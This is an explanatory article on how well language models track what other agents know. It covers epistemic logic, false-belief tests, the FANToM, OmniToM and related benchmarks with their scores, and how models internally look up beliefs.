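# How well language models track what other agents know

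## What it means to know what another agent knows

Epistemic reasoning about other agents means working out what each agent knows, what each knows about the others' knowledge, and how this changes as things happen. People do it constantly and mostly without noticing, as when they mention a new deadline only to colleagues who missed the meeting where it was announced. Psychologists treat the skill as part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and aims to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Logicians have built formal models of this reasoning since the mid-twentieth century. Mostly since 2023, researchers have also tested it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

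A short example shows most of the difficulties in working out what another agent knows. Ana, Ben and Cara watch a coin go into a red box. Ben leaves the room. Ana moves the coin to a blue box while Cara watches. Then Cara leaves, and Ana finds Ben and tells him that the coin is in the blue box.

The agents here are Ana, Ben and Cara, but an agent can also be an AI system. A fact is a statement about the scenario that is true or false, such as "The coin is in the red box." An event is anything that happens, and an agent has access to it by being present and attentive or by hearing about it afterwards.

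| Event | Where the coin is | Who knows where it is | Who knows that Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three watch the coin go into the red box | Red | Ana, Ben, Cara | Ana, Ben, Cara |
| Ben leaves | Red | Ana, Ben, Cara | Ana, Ben, Cara |
| Ana moves the coin while Cara watches | Blue | Ana, Cara | Nobody, since Ben doesn't |
| Cara leaves | Blue | Ana, Cara | Nobody |
| Ana tells Ben | Blue | Ana, Ben, Cara | Ana, Ben |

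At the end, all three know where the coin is, but Cara does not know that Ben does. She saw him leave before the move and has no reason to think anyone has told him, so she will expect him to look in the red box. Tracking only the coin won't produce that answer. A record of who was in the room won't either, because Ben heard about the move rather than seeing it.

Two of the changes happen to people who are elsewhere at the time. Ben's belief about the coin becomes false when Ana moves it, although he has done and noticed nothing. Cara's belief about Ben also becomes false when Ana speaks to him. An agent's epistemic state is everything the agent knows, believes and leaves open at a given moment. Each of these changes is an epistemic state transition that a correct reasoner has to register.

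### Knowledge, belief and their orders

An agent can believe something false but can only know something true. If Ben knows that the coin is in the red box, then it is in the red box. In the third row, Ben has a false belief about where the coin is. If asked at that point, he would claim to know where it is, so he is also mistaken about his own knowledge.

The second row follows the usual convention in stories of this kind, which lets agents assume that things stay where they last saw them. A strict logician could object that Ben stops knowing where the coin is as soon as the door closes, because he can't see the boxes from outside and so can't rule out a move. Cara's place in the last row depends on the same convention, since Ana could have moved the coin back after Cara left. Both readings are defensible, but they give different answers, so a test question that doesn't specify which one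 applies has no single correct answer.

An agent's knowledge of the facts is first-order knowledge, and its knowledge of what another agent knows about the facts is second-order knowledge. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) counts orders by the number of mental states a reasoner must attribute to answer a question. "Where does Ben think the coin is?" requires one attribution, and "Where does Cara think Ben will look?" requires two. "Ana knows that Cara doesn't know that Ben knows where the coin is" involves three. A question's wording can make it look harder than it is, because its effective order, the number of distinct events needed to work out these mental states, is sometimes lower than the number of mental states.

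Common knowledge is the limit of this stacking, where everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis's example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), is the traffic light. Each driver must know that red means stop, know that the other drivers know it, and know that everyone knows that everyone does. In the first row of the table, the position of the coin is common knowledge because all three watched it and saw one another watching. In the last row, everybody knows where the coin is, but its position is not common knowledge. Ben can't tell whether Cara knows unless Ana mentions that Cara was there for the move.

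### Possible worlds

Logicians make "knows" precise by means of possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way the facts could be, given what an agent has learned. If the only open question is which of two boxes holds the coin, there are two worlds. Add the question of whether Cara is still in the building and there are four, and every further yes-or-no fact doubles the number. The definition of knowledge, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962, is then short:

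> Agent *i* knows a statement if it is true in every world that *i* cannot rule out.

In symbols, *K*ᵢφ ("agent *i* knows that φ") holds at a world *w* if and only if φ holds at every world *w′* that *i* cannot tell apart from *w*. A cautious Ben, standing in the corridor, accepts that somebody may have moved the coin, so he can't rule out either box and doesn't know which one holds it. He does know that the coin is in one of the two, because that is true in both worlds he considers possible.

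Nested knowledge uses the same definition and more worlds. Here is the final scene of the story with a cautious Ben, on the assumption that nobody touched the coin again after Cara left:

```
w1: coin in blue box, Ana has told Ben       (the actual world)
w2: coin in blue box, Ana has not told Ben
w3: coin in red box,  Ana has not told Ben

Cara cannot tell w1 from w2.
Ben cannot tell w2 from w3.
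```

In *w1* Ben can rule out both of the other worlds, so he knows that the coin is in the blue box. Cara can't tell *w1* from *w2*, but the coin is in the blue box in both, so she knows it too. In *w2*, however, Ben doesn't know where the coin is, and Cara can't rule out *w2*, so she doesn't know that he knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same three-world structure as its standard illustration of two agents who know the same thing without both being aware that they share this knowledge.

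*w1* and *w2* agree about the coin and differ only in what Ben has heard. A reasoner who kept only one world for each position of the coin could not represent Cara's ignorance of what Ben has heard. Deeper nesting requires more worlds that agree about the coin but differ in what the agents know, and no fixed, finite set of worlds can accommodate every nested statement. In this model, a fact is common knowledge if it holds in every world reachable by any chain of these links, regardless of which agents they belong to. Cara's link leads from *w1* to *w2*, and Ben's link leads from there to *w3*, where the coin is in the red box, so it is not common knowledge in *w1* that the coin is in the blue box.

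The definition requires an agent to know every logical consequence of what he knows, which no person does. Its strictest version also requires him to know, of each thing he doesn't know, that he doesn't know it. Hintikka rejected that second requirement, but computer scientists and game theorists often keep it for idealised agents who reason as far as logic allows. The strictness is useful for marking answers to a puzzle because it fixes what follows from the story, but it makes the definition a much less plausible account of what a real person in Cara's position would work out on her way home.

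### How events change what agents know

Worlds and links describe a single moment. Dynamic epistemic logic adds the events that lead from one moment to the next. The simplest is a truthful announcement that everyone hears and trusts, which removes every world in which the announced statement is false, for all agents at once (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, 2016). If Ana had called out "It's in the blue box" to Ben and Cara together, she would have removed *w3* and, with it, the last possibility that anyone was ignorant. Announcing a plain fact in this way makes it common knowledge. The muddy children puzzle, in which children work out from one another's answers whether their own foreheads are dirty, uses repeated rounds of such removals. Some statements about knowledge itself are exceptions. "The coin is in the blue box and Ben doesn't know it" can be true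 when Ana begins to say it and false once Ben has understood it.

A physical move changes the facts inside a world instead of removing worlds. A move that some agents miss is harder to model, because the agents then disagree about what happened. Logicians model such events the same way as worlds, with links for what each agent considers possible. In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander (2014) did this for a children's story with the same structure as the first half of the coin story, and his method applies directly here.

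There are two candidate events. In one, the coin moves from the red box to the blue box, and in the other, nothing happens. Ana and Cara are watching, so they consider only the first possible. Ben trusts that things stay put, so he considers only the second possible. Before the move there is one world, with the coin in the red box. Pairing it with the first event gives the actual world, where the coin is in the blue box. Pairing it with the second gives a copy of the original world, with the coin still in the red box. An agent has a link between two of the new worlds only if that agent had a link between the corresponding old worlds and has one between the corresponding events. Ana's and Cara's links from the actual world therefore lead only back to it, while Ben's leads only to the red-box copy. Nothing has happened for anybody in that copy, so Ben also believes that Ana and Cara believe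 the coin is in the red box.

Belief differs from knowledge in that it can be false. When an agent believes something false, the actual world is not among the worlds the agent considers possible. Knowledge never rules out the actual world, so in a model of knowledge every world must have a link to itself, which guarantees that whatever an agent knows is true. A model of belief must drop this requirement. Logicians usually replace it with a weaker one, that each agent considers at least one world possible, so that nobody believes a contradiction.

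The looser model has a problem at the last step of the story. When Ana tells the trusting Ben that the coin is in the blue box, her remark rules out every world in which it is in the red box. Those were the only worlds he considered possible, so he has none left, and by definition an agent with no worlds believes everything. Bolander points to plausibility models as the remedy. In these, an agent ranks worlds instead of discarding the unlikely ones, and falls back on the next most plausible world when the first turns out to be wrong. The cautious Ben doesn't need this because he always considered the blue box possible. Correcting a false belief therefore takes a more complex model than informing someone who is unsure.

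Bolander also found a fault in the simple version of the move. It builds Ben's absence into the event, so it would give him a false belief even in a story where he never left the room. Bolander fixed this by making "Ben sees Ana" one of the facts of the scenario and having the links depend on it. He then tried the repaired version on a second story. John puts chocolate in a drawer, leaves, and peeks back through the window, unseen, as Mary moves the chocolate to a box. Both then know it is in the box, but Mary believes John still thinks it is in the drawer. This is the same situation as Cara's, except that it involves a window instead of a conversation.

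### The false-belief test

Both of Bolander's stories come from developmental psychology. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) describes the classic version, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. Four- and five-year-olds often correctly choose the cupboard, while three-year-olds typically choose the drawer. In the best-known variant, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box. In another, the experimenter shows the child a crayon box that turns out to hold candies, and asks what someone who has never looked inside will think is in it.

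Psychologists favour false beliefs over true ones because, when Maxi's belief matches the facts, a child can answer correctly just by reporting where the chocolate is. The experimenter then can't tell whether the child understands what Maxi believes. Most studies also include control questions, such as where the chocolate really is, to identify children who haven't followed the story.

By the late 1990s, some researchers held that much younger children understand false belief but fail to show it because the tasks are needlessly confusing. Wellman and colleagues tested this by pooling 178 studies. Across countries and versions of the task, children went from below chance to above chance during the preschool years. Guessing would have made the youngest children right about half the time, but they consistently answered with the real location, as though Maxi must know whatever they knew.

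### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

Early in 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass theory-of-mind tests at about the level of nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details in Kosinski's stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to Sam believing that it held chocolate. In another, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and the model gave a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was still in the basket. Ullman argued that a few such failures should outweigh many passes, just as a pupil who knows the times tables but fails completely at 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply. For *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Kosinski wrote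 40 tasks of eight scenarios each, including true-belief controls, and counted a task as solved only if the model answered all eight correctly. GPT-3-davinci-003, from the GPT-3.5 generation, solved 20% of the tasks, which largely supports Ullman's doubts about that generation. ChatGPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-olds.

Other researchers joined both sides of the debate. Natalie Shapira and colleagues named *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its audience. Chen and colleagues count them among those who consider the models' abilities superficial and unstable. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, examined why models make mistakes about the transparent bag. They found that the models often failed to make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent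 container will recognise what is in it. If that is the cause, the models misjudge whether Sam can see the popcorn, but they may still reason correctly from what a person can see to what that person believes.

The distinction between tracking minds and matching familiar stories now seems too coarse. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) treats memorising a puzzle as the extreme case of recognising a type of problem and applying its usual solution. A model can do this successfully with stories it has not seen before, so success on a story with new names and props is only weak evidence that it tracks what agents know. A better test changes what the agents can observe so that the usual solution no longer works.

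### Thinking and nonthinking models

Any score on these tests also depends on whether the model could work on the problem before answering. A nonthinking model must answer at once, while a thinking model can write out its reasoning first and draw on it when it answers. Developers produce this behaviour through further training, and Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that it improves results on tasks involving logic and relations between things. With the coin story, a thinking model can write out the table row by row and read Cara's ignorance off the last line, whereas a nonthinking model has to reach the same answer without one. Ullman tested GPT-3.5 without any written reasoning, giving it an unfinished sentence about what Sam believed and recording the probability of the next word. His figures therefore don't show how well the same model would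 have done if it could first write out who had seen what.

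## Tracking who saw what as agents come and go

Filling in the table for the coin story takes patience more than insight. If a story states every arrival, departure and move, a person or a computer program can work through it one event at a time:

1. Write down what each agent knows at the start.
2. Keep a record of where every agent is, and update it whenever someone enters or leaves.
3. Add each event to the record of every agent who had access to it, and to nobody else's.
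4. Leave an agent's last view of a fact in place until that agent sees or hears something that replaces it.

One of the stories in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) is short enough to follow from beginning to end.

| Event | Where the harmonica is | Who is in the dorm | Where Nicholas thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas enters the hostel dorm | Not stated | Nicholas | Not stated |
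| Julia enters | Not stated | Nicholas, Julia | Not stated |
| Nicholas moves the harmonica to a canvas bag | Canvas bag | Nicholas, Julia | Canvas bag |
| Nicholas leaves | Canvas bag | Julia | Canvas bag |
| Julia moves the harmonica to a leather pouch | Leather pouch | Julia | Canvas bag |

Nicholas is away when Julia moves the harmonica, so only her record includes the move (step 3), and he still believes the harmonica is in the canvas bag (step 4). Models in the study wrote logs much like this table. In one format, they restated the whole scene and Nicholas's belief after every event. In another, they repeated each line of the story with a note on who was still in the dorm, and stated Nicholas's belief only in the final answer.

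Researchers already use programs of this kind to mark tests. The software behind *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) records the facts and each character's beliefs as it builds a story, then produces questions and answers from that record without using a language model for that step. Simple bookkeeping can therefore answer any question that a model gets wrong on this test, including those about nested beliefs, such as Anne not knowing that Charles knows about the salt on an apple.

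Step 3 requires the most judgement. The simplest rule, given in a prompt printed in *PICTURE* (2026), is that characters perceive everything that happens where they are and nothing that happens elsewhere, and that whoever acts perceives the action. In the prompt's example, Noah leaves the living room, and both he and Emma perceive this. Emma's perception is easy to overlook, but it matters because she now knows that Noah will miss whatever happens there next, and her later beliefs about what he believes depend on that.

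### Where presence and access come apart

The location rule gives puzzles clear answers, but applying it requires knowing when each person was present, not just who took part in the scene. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Kailey, who leaves a conversation to get coffee. While she is gone, Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. Kailey then returns and the conversation continues. If a record showed only that she took part, a reader would wrongly conclude that she knows the breed. Someone who joins late likewise misses everything said before they arrived.

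Agents also keep what they know when they leave. In another of their conversations, Hazel tells Zachary and Cory that she invests in index funds and a retirement account, then leaves to see to her pet. Alec arrives afterwards. A list of those who know what Hazel invests in has to include Hazel even though she has left, and exclude Alec because he wasn't there when she said it.

People who rejoin a conversation usually get a summary, which tells them only part of what they missed. When Gina rejoins a conversation about exercise, Sabrina tells her that they were discussing their most challenging workouts. Gina now knows the topic but not what Anna said about staying motivated. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which is about structured memory for writing long fiction, has rules for such cases. A character's knowledge must rest on something specific, such as seeing, hearing, reading or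 inferring, and a character involved in an event does not automatically know every fact about it. If Mara hands Leon a key, he knows that he has it but may not know what it opens. Under the same rules, a remark doesn't prove that the listener accepted it. Ben could have heard Ana say that the coin was in the blue box and not believed her.

An agent can also be present for an event without witnessing it, like a guest asleep on the sofa. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a test of how well models understand long videos such as films, accounts for this by listing each event's participants and witnesses separately. The model must then decide whether a character is present in a scene and which of its events the character witnessed. Stories seldom make it explicit who is paying attention, so a model has to infer this from details such as headphones or a turned back.

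Secret observation is the reverse case. In Bolander's second story, John watches the move through the window from outside. A reasoner that relies on a record of locations would conclude that he missed the move, and so get his belief wrong. Correcting John's entry isn't enough, because Mary thinks he saw nothing. The reasoner has to treat his peeking as a separate event with its own witnesses, and apply step 3 to it as well as to the move.

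### The FANToM conversations

Kim and colleagues built FANToM to test whether models can track who knows what in conversations, where nobody writes "Carlos did not see this". It has about 10,000 questions on 256 small-talk conversations, written by an earlier OpenAI model, in which characters leave and return for everyday reasons such as a phone call or an expiring parking meter. For each fact that a character missed, there are two candidate answers, one based on the part the character missed and one based only on what the character heard. The model reads the whole conversation, so to answer correctly it has to leave out the part the character missed. The wrong answers also share more words with the conversation than the right ones do, which penalises a model that merely matches words.

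How well a model understood a conversation did not reliably predict how well it tracked who had heard it. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had the highest word-overlap score of all the models on factual questions, 77.6, but was right only 29.3% of the time when it had to say in its own words what an absent character believed. The June 2023 version scored lower on the factual questions, at 62.9, but much higher on the belief questions, at 65.3%.

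For each fact, the benchmark includes several forms of the same underlying question: who has this information? The table gives scores for the June version of GPT-4, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

| Form of the question | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with written reasoning | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two statements of what a character believes | 73.3 | 80.6 | 93.8 |
| List everyone who can answer a question of fact | 37.8 | 51.1 | 90.6 |
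| List everyone who knows a stated fact | 36.4 | 63.6 | 90.6 |
| Yes or no: can this character answer the question? | 85.9 | 88.5 | – |
| Yes or no: does this character know the fact? | 90.3 | 92.1 | – |
| All of the above right for the same fact | 12.3 | 26.6 | 87.5 |

The bottom row is the strict score, which Kim and colleagues introduced to catch what they call illusory theory of mind, where a model answers correctly in one format but incorrectly in another that requires the same reasoning. By that standard, GPT-4's 73.3% on the two-way choice meant little. These figures are for models that read only the relevant part of the conversation. When GPT-4 read the whole conversation, its strict score without written reasoning fell to 4.5.

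### Why listing everyone who knows is harder

Listing names is harder than the two-way choice partly because the model has to judge every person correctly. A model that guesses has a 50% chance of getting the two-way choice right. With four people, there are sixteen possible lists, and a list with one name too many or too few gets no credit. Even a model that judges each person correctly nine times in ten will get all four right only about 66% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

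GPT-4's yes-or-no score on who knew a stated fact was 90.3, and the conversations average slightly under four people per fact, so its lists should have been right about two-thirds of the time. They were right 36.4% of the time. This comparison is rough because the yes-or-no score is an F1 score, which isn't quite the same as the share of correct answers. Still, the list format seems to add difficulty. A plausible reason is that a yes-or-no question names the character, which points the model to that character's arrivals and departures, while a list question names nobody, so the model has to check each person unprompted.

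Finding the fact doesn't seem to be the main problem. To answer "Who can answer this question?", the model must find the answer and then work out who heard it, whereas "Who knows this fact?" supplies the answer. The extra step lowered GPT-4's scores when the questions were asked in yes-or-no form, but its scores were almost the same for both questions when it had to list who knew.

In 2023, when the models listed who knew something, they more often included people who didn't know than left out people who did. When Kim and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, the models wrongly included fewer people, but most of them left out more people who did know.

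### The rerun of June 2026

In June 2026 Lukas Frei reran FANToM on newer models, using 174 question sets, a fifth of the benchmark, chosen to keep its mix of belief questions and conversation lengths. On the strict score GPT-5.5 reached 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. The models still did much better when choosing between two stated beliefs than when listing who knew something. The students Kim and colleagues tested in 2023 had scored about the same on every question format.

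Some of the rise from 12.3 may come from a change in grading. Kim and colleagues used software that searched answers for set phrases, which can mark an oddly worded correct answer wrong, while Frei used a small language model as the grader. Also, if the newer models reasoned before answering, GPT-4's 26.6 is a fairer baseline than its 12.3. Neither factor comes close to explaining a rise this large, most of which is probably real improvement.

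The human score is uncertain. Eleven student volunteers worked through 32 question sets between them and got 28 entirely right. With so few sets, the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 95%, compared with about 60% to 74% for GPT-5.5. The students also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant after the lists, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake. People probably still do better than GPT-5.5 on this test, but the gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

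Frei describes two ways the newer models go wrong. The first is ignoring that someone arrived late. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities, and Nathaniel joins only after that. Claude Opus 4.8 nevertheless credited Nathaniel with knowing about the volunteering, which is a clear failure of step 3.

The second is to demand explicit confirmation. Cheyenne, Jada and Cash are talking about support networks when Tatianna joins and explains how she has used her own hardships to help others. Jada replies, in Cash's hearing, that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity. Frei argues that this is enough to conclude that Cash has the information, but GPT-5.5 required a clearer sign. Such excess caution hurts accuracy most on the list questions, where the newer models tend to leave people out. Written reasoning had a similar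 effect on the 2023 models. A model that requires proof that each person knows something will exclude the latecomers, but it may also exclude people who listened silently.

### Disputable gold answers

Some of FANToM's gold answers, the ones the benchmark counts as correct, are debatable. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, then Nina comes in saying that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The gold answer is that Collin believes Nina doesn't know the tradition, because she was absent when he described it. The tested model answered that he believes she does. The model is right if Collin has mistaken Nina for Elena, and Frei accepts that its answer is not obviously wrong.

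A reader of Frei's post argued that the benchmark is built around who has access to information, while a model may be organising the conversation around who the speakers think one another are. If so, some apparent tracking failures would come from a different interpretation of who is in the scene. Frei agreed that these are competing explanations and suggested that tests should also examine the reasoning behind an answer.

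Gina's case shows a milder form of the problem. After she returns, she hears Anna say that upbeat songs help her get going, and according to the gold answer Gina believes that Anna used such songs to stay motivated through difficult workouts. She might believe that, but she might equally say that she doesn't know, since she missed that part. Kim and colleagues removed the question sets that human checkers flagged as erroneous, about 8.6% of the total, but this one is among their printed samples. Faulty items limit the score that any model or person can reach. That would matter a great deal for comparing models that score in the high eighties, but it matters less at 67, particularly as Nathaniel's case isn't ambiguous in this way.

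### Writing out every agent's beliefs

Another way to examine a model's reasoning is to have it list everything each agent believes. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) does this with 895 short stories from an existing benchmark called ToMBench. In one of them, a standard false-belief story, Xiao Gang and Zhang Wei find a shirt in a box, Zhang Wei leaves, and Xiao Gang moves the shirt to a drawer. Llama-3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered all six questions about this story correctly, including where Xiao Gang thinks Zhang Wei will look (the box). But when it listed the agents' beliefs, it wrote that Xiao Gang believes Zhang Wei knows about the move, which contradicts that answer. The list and the answers came from separate requests, so the list doesn't show how the model reached its answers. It does show that a model can answer all six questions correctly and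 still make a basic mistake about who had access to what.

The test has two stages. In the first, the model extracts the story's facts and each agent's beliefs, including beliefs about other agents' beliefs. In the second, it receives a ready-made list of facts and beliefs and labels each one for seven properties, including whether it is true, how the agent acquired it, and who else has access to it.

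Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best first-stage score, with an F1 of 61.6. F1, again the measure here, drops both when a model misses expected beliefs and when it adds others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.5 on facts stated in the story but 52.9 on what individual agents believed about those facts. Mistral-Small 24B scored 86.1 and 42.3. In the second stage, every model's accuracy on the access label was among its lowest, ranging from 56% to 75% across models. Always giving the most common label would score 50%. Bawatneh and colleagues call this an actor-specific belief-tracking bottleneck, meaning that the models extract what happened fairly well but have trouble assigning it to the agents who know it.

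The access label marks information as private if it belongs to one agent, public if it is common ground for everyone in the story, and shared if it is common ground for only some of them. By the end of the coin story, the coin's new position is shared, because Ana and Ben each know that the other knows it and Cara is left out. Several models hardly ever recognised shared information. Mistral-Small labelled 91% of the private items correctly but only 10% of the shared ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 78% of the shared ones correctly.

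The bottleneck may be less severe than it looks, for two reasons. The first-stage scores depend heavily on which language model judges whether two statements mean the same thing. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama-3.3 as the judge raised the scores by 14 to 19 points but barely changed the ranking. The labels also follow conventions that a model may not guess from a short definition. On 21 hand-annotated stories, fuller instructions and two worked examples raised Llama-3.3's overall labelling accuracy from 81.6% to 93.1%, so it had probably been confused about the labels as well as the agents. The drop from facts to beliefs is better evidence of a bottleneck, but it is also imperfect, because it is easier to agree on a story's stated facts than on which beliefs belong on the list.

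### Recovering an earlier belief

Step 4 replaces an agent's old view with its new one. This is enough to report what the agent believes now, but many questions are about what it believed before. For example, to understand why a customer turned up without a reservation, a manager needs to know what the customer believed at the time, even if somebody has since explained the rules. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested whether models can recover the earlier belief as well as the current one.

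The researchers had pairs of language-model agents hold conversations about everyday matters such as booking a table. Before each remark, the speaker wrote a private thought that the other agent couldn't see. The researchers planned when an agent would change its mind. In one example, Alex wants to book an anniversary dinner and assumes the restaurant takes same-day bookings, until he learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. Other models then answered multiple-choice questions about what Alex believed before the change, what he believed after it, and when it happened. There were 5,794 questions in all, including ordinary false-belief and second-order ones. A model that guessed would get 25% right.

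| Question | Average of six models | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the belief change? | 67.5% | 76.1% | 47.2% |
| What does the agent believe after the change? | 63.9% | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| What did someone wrongly assume? (false belief) | 44.7% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| What did the agent believe before the change? | 27.7% | 40.9% | 12.1% |

On average, the six models did barely better than chance on questions about the earlier belief, although they could usually identify when it had changed. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1%, which is too far below chance to be guessing. It most likely chose the updated belief, which is one of the four options in the published example. Three-year-olds make a similar mistake about where Maxi will look for his chocolate. Nguyen and colleagues compare the pattern to recency bias in human memory, where the latest information carries too much weight,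 and to interference, where a new memory makes an older one harder to recall.

We can infer little from the study about the best models of 2026, because the strongest of the six it tested was Llama 3.3 70B, and the others included GPT-4o mini and two small Llama models. Only 340 of the questions were about the earlier belief. The agents also announced their changes of mind with phrases such as "Actually" and "I just realized", which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge may have cued the models. Such phrases would draw attention to the change and the new belief, but not to the old one. No people took the test, so we don't know how well a human reader would remember Alex's first assumption. Still, the larger model's gap of 30 points is hard to explain by wording alone. A simple remedy, in principle, is for a record to add each new belief below the old one, with the time of the change, instead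 of overwriting it.

### How a model looks up a belief

All these tests evaluate a model by what it writes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked inside three open-weight models to see how they arrive at an answer, using very simple stories. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains.

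A language model splits text into tokens, which are roughly words, and holds a long list of numbers for each one. It revises these numbers through a series of layers, and at each layer a later token can draw on information stored at earlier ones. Prakash and colleagues found that the models tag each character, object and state (here, a drink) by its order of appearance. They call these tags ordering IDs. The model stores the tags for Bob and the bottle at the word "beer", and those for Carla and the cup at the word "coffee". This binds each character, object and state together. When a question arrives, the model looks back for a stored pair that matches:

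```
Stored at "beer":    character 1 + object 1  ->  state 1
Stored at "coffee":  character 2 + object 2  ->  state 2

Bob and the bottle:  character 1 + object 1  ->  state 1  ->  "beer"
Bob and the cup:     character 1 + object 2  ->  no match ->  "unknown"
```

The retrieval takes two lookbacks. The first finds the tag of the right state ("state 1"), and the second uses that tag to fetch the word ("beer"). The model leaves tagged information along the text and looks up what it needs once it has a question. This differs from the running log a reader might expect from Nicholas's story, in which the model would update an entry for Bob after each event.

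The evidence comes from transplanting numbers from one run of the model into another. In one experiment, the correct answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink. The researchers ran the model on a different story, where the correct answer was "tea", the first drink, and inserted the numbers from that run's last token into the original run. If those numbers already encoded the word, the model should output "tea". If they encoded only the tag "state 1", it should output "beer", the first drink in the original story and the right answer to neither question. In Llama-3-70B, a transplant at any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer" and a transplant after layer 56 produced "tea", so the model retrieves the word somewhere in between.

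Adding the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes what Bob knows. He now believes that the cup contains coffee, although he didn't fill it. Prakash and colleagues found that the model handles this with a third lookback. It creates a tag for the visibility sentence, keeps one copy there and passes another to the words that follow, including the question. Matching the two copies lets the model retrieve information from the visibility sentence. Between layers 24 and 31, transplanting either copy alone had no effect, but transplanting both changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. The researchers' best guess, which they call speculative, is that the model retrieves Carla's ordering ID. It could then use Carla's entry to answer a question about Bob and the cup, and the search that failed before would find "coffee".

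This counts against the view that models succeed on such stories only through loose word association. However, the finding applies to questions that the models answered correctly. The stories also leave out most of what makes tracking difficult. Nobody arrives or leaves, each container gets one drink and keeps it, and the prompt includes the rule that a character forms a belief only by acting or observing. If Bob had emptied the bottle and refilled it with water, two entries would match Bob and the bottle, and the model would need another way to tell the old one from the new. Prakash and colleagues didn't test that case. The trouble with earlier beliefs might begin there, but that is a guess.

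Even with two characters, weaker models had more trouble when the story involved observation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72% of the questions correctly when nobody could see anybody else and 31% when the story specified who could see whom, while Llama-3-70B scored 95% and 92%. Prakash and colleagues then added a third character with a third container. All three models they had studied could handle this version when nobody could see anybody else, but none consistently solved it when some characters could see others.

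## Learning from public announcements and from others' answers

In the stories so far, agents learned a fact by witnessing an event or hearing somebody describe it. They can also learn from what somebody else doesn't know. If a colleague who has read the whole budget says she doesn't know whether your project survived, you can conclude, without reading the budget yourself, that it doesn't contain the answer. To infer this, you have to know what she has read and what she would have said if the answer had been there.

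### The muddy children puzzle

The standard exercise in this kind of learning is the muddy children puzzle. According to *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, a notice from the ILLC, a logic institute in Amsterdam, the earliest known source is from early nineteenth-century France, and the puzzle has been widespread since the 1950s. It therefore probably appears many times in a language model's training data, usually with the solution.

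Of three children, *a*, *b* and *c*, the first two have mud on their foreheads and *c* doesn't. Each child can see the other two foreheads but not her own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks them whether they know if they are muddy. They answer truthfully and at the same time, and everybody hears the answers. Everything except who is muddy is common knowledge from the start, including the fact that the children reason perfectly.

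Each possible world can be written as three letters, M for muddy and C for clean, in the order *a*, *b*, *c*. The actual world is MMC. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which presents a program for verifying conversations with language models, works through the same example.

| Step | What everybody hears | Worlds still possible | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | All combinations | 8 |
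| Father speaks | At least one child is muddy | All except CCC | 7 |
| Round 1 | No child knows | MMM, MMC, MCM, CMM | 4 |
| Round 2 | *a* and *b* know, *c* doesn't | MMC | 1 |

If only one child were muddy, she would see two clean faces and know in round 1 that she was muddy. Nobody knows in round 1, which rules out the three worlds with one muddy child. In round 2, *a* sees that *b* is muddy and *c* is clean, which fits MMC and CMC. CMC is already ruled out, so *a* knows she is muddy, and *b* reasons the same way. Child *c* sees two muddy faces and can't yet rule out MMM. If all three were muddy, nobody would have known in round 2, so when *c* hears that *a* and *b* know, she can tell that she is clean and says so in round 3.

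The father's remark changes what the children know about one another, even though every child can already see mud on somebody. Before he speaks, *a* thinks she might be clean, in which case *b* would see two clean faces. So *a* doesn't know that *b* knows that somebody is muddy. Without the remark, all eight worlds would stay open, and since no child could work out her own state in any of them, an "I don't know" would rule nothing out. *Muddy Waters* (2025) says such puzzles usually need an initial announcement to make statements of ignorance informative.

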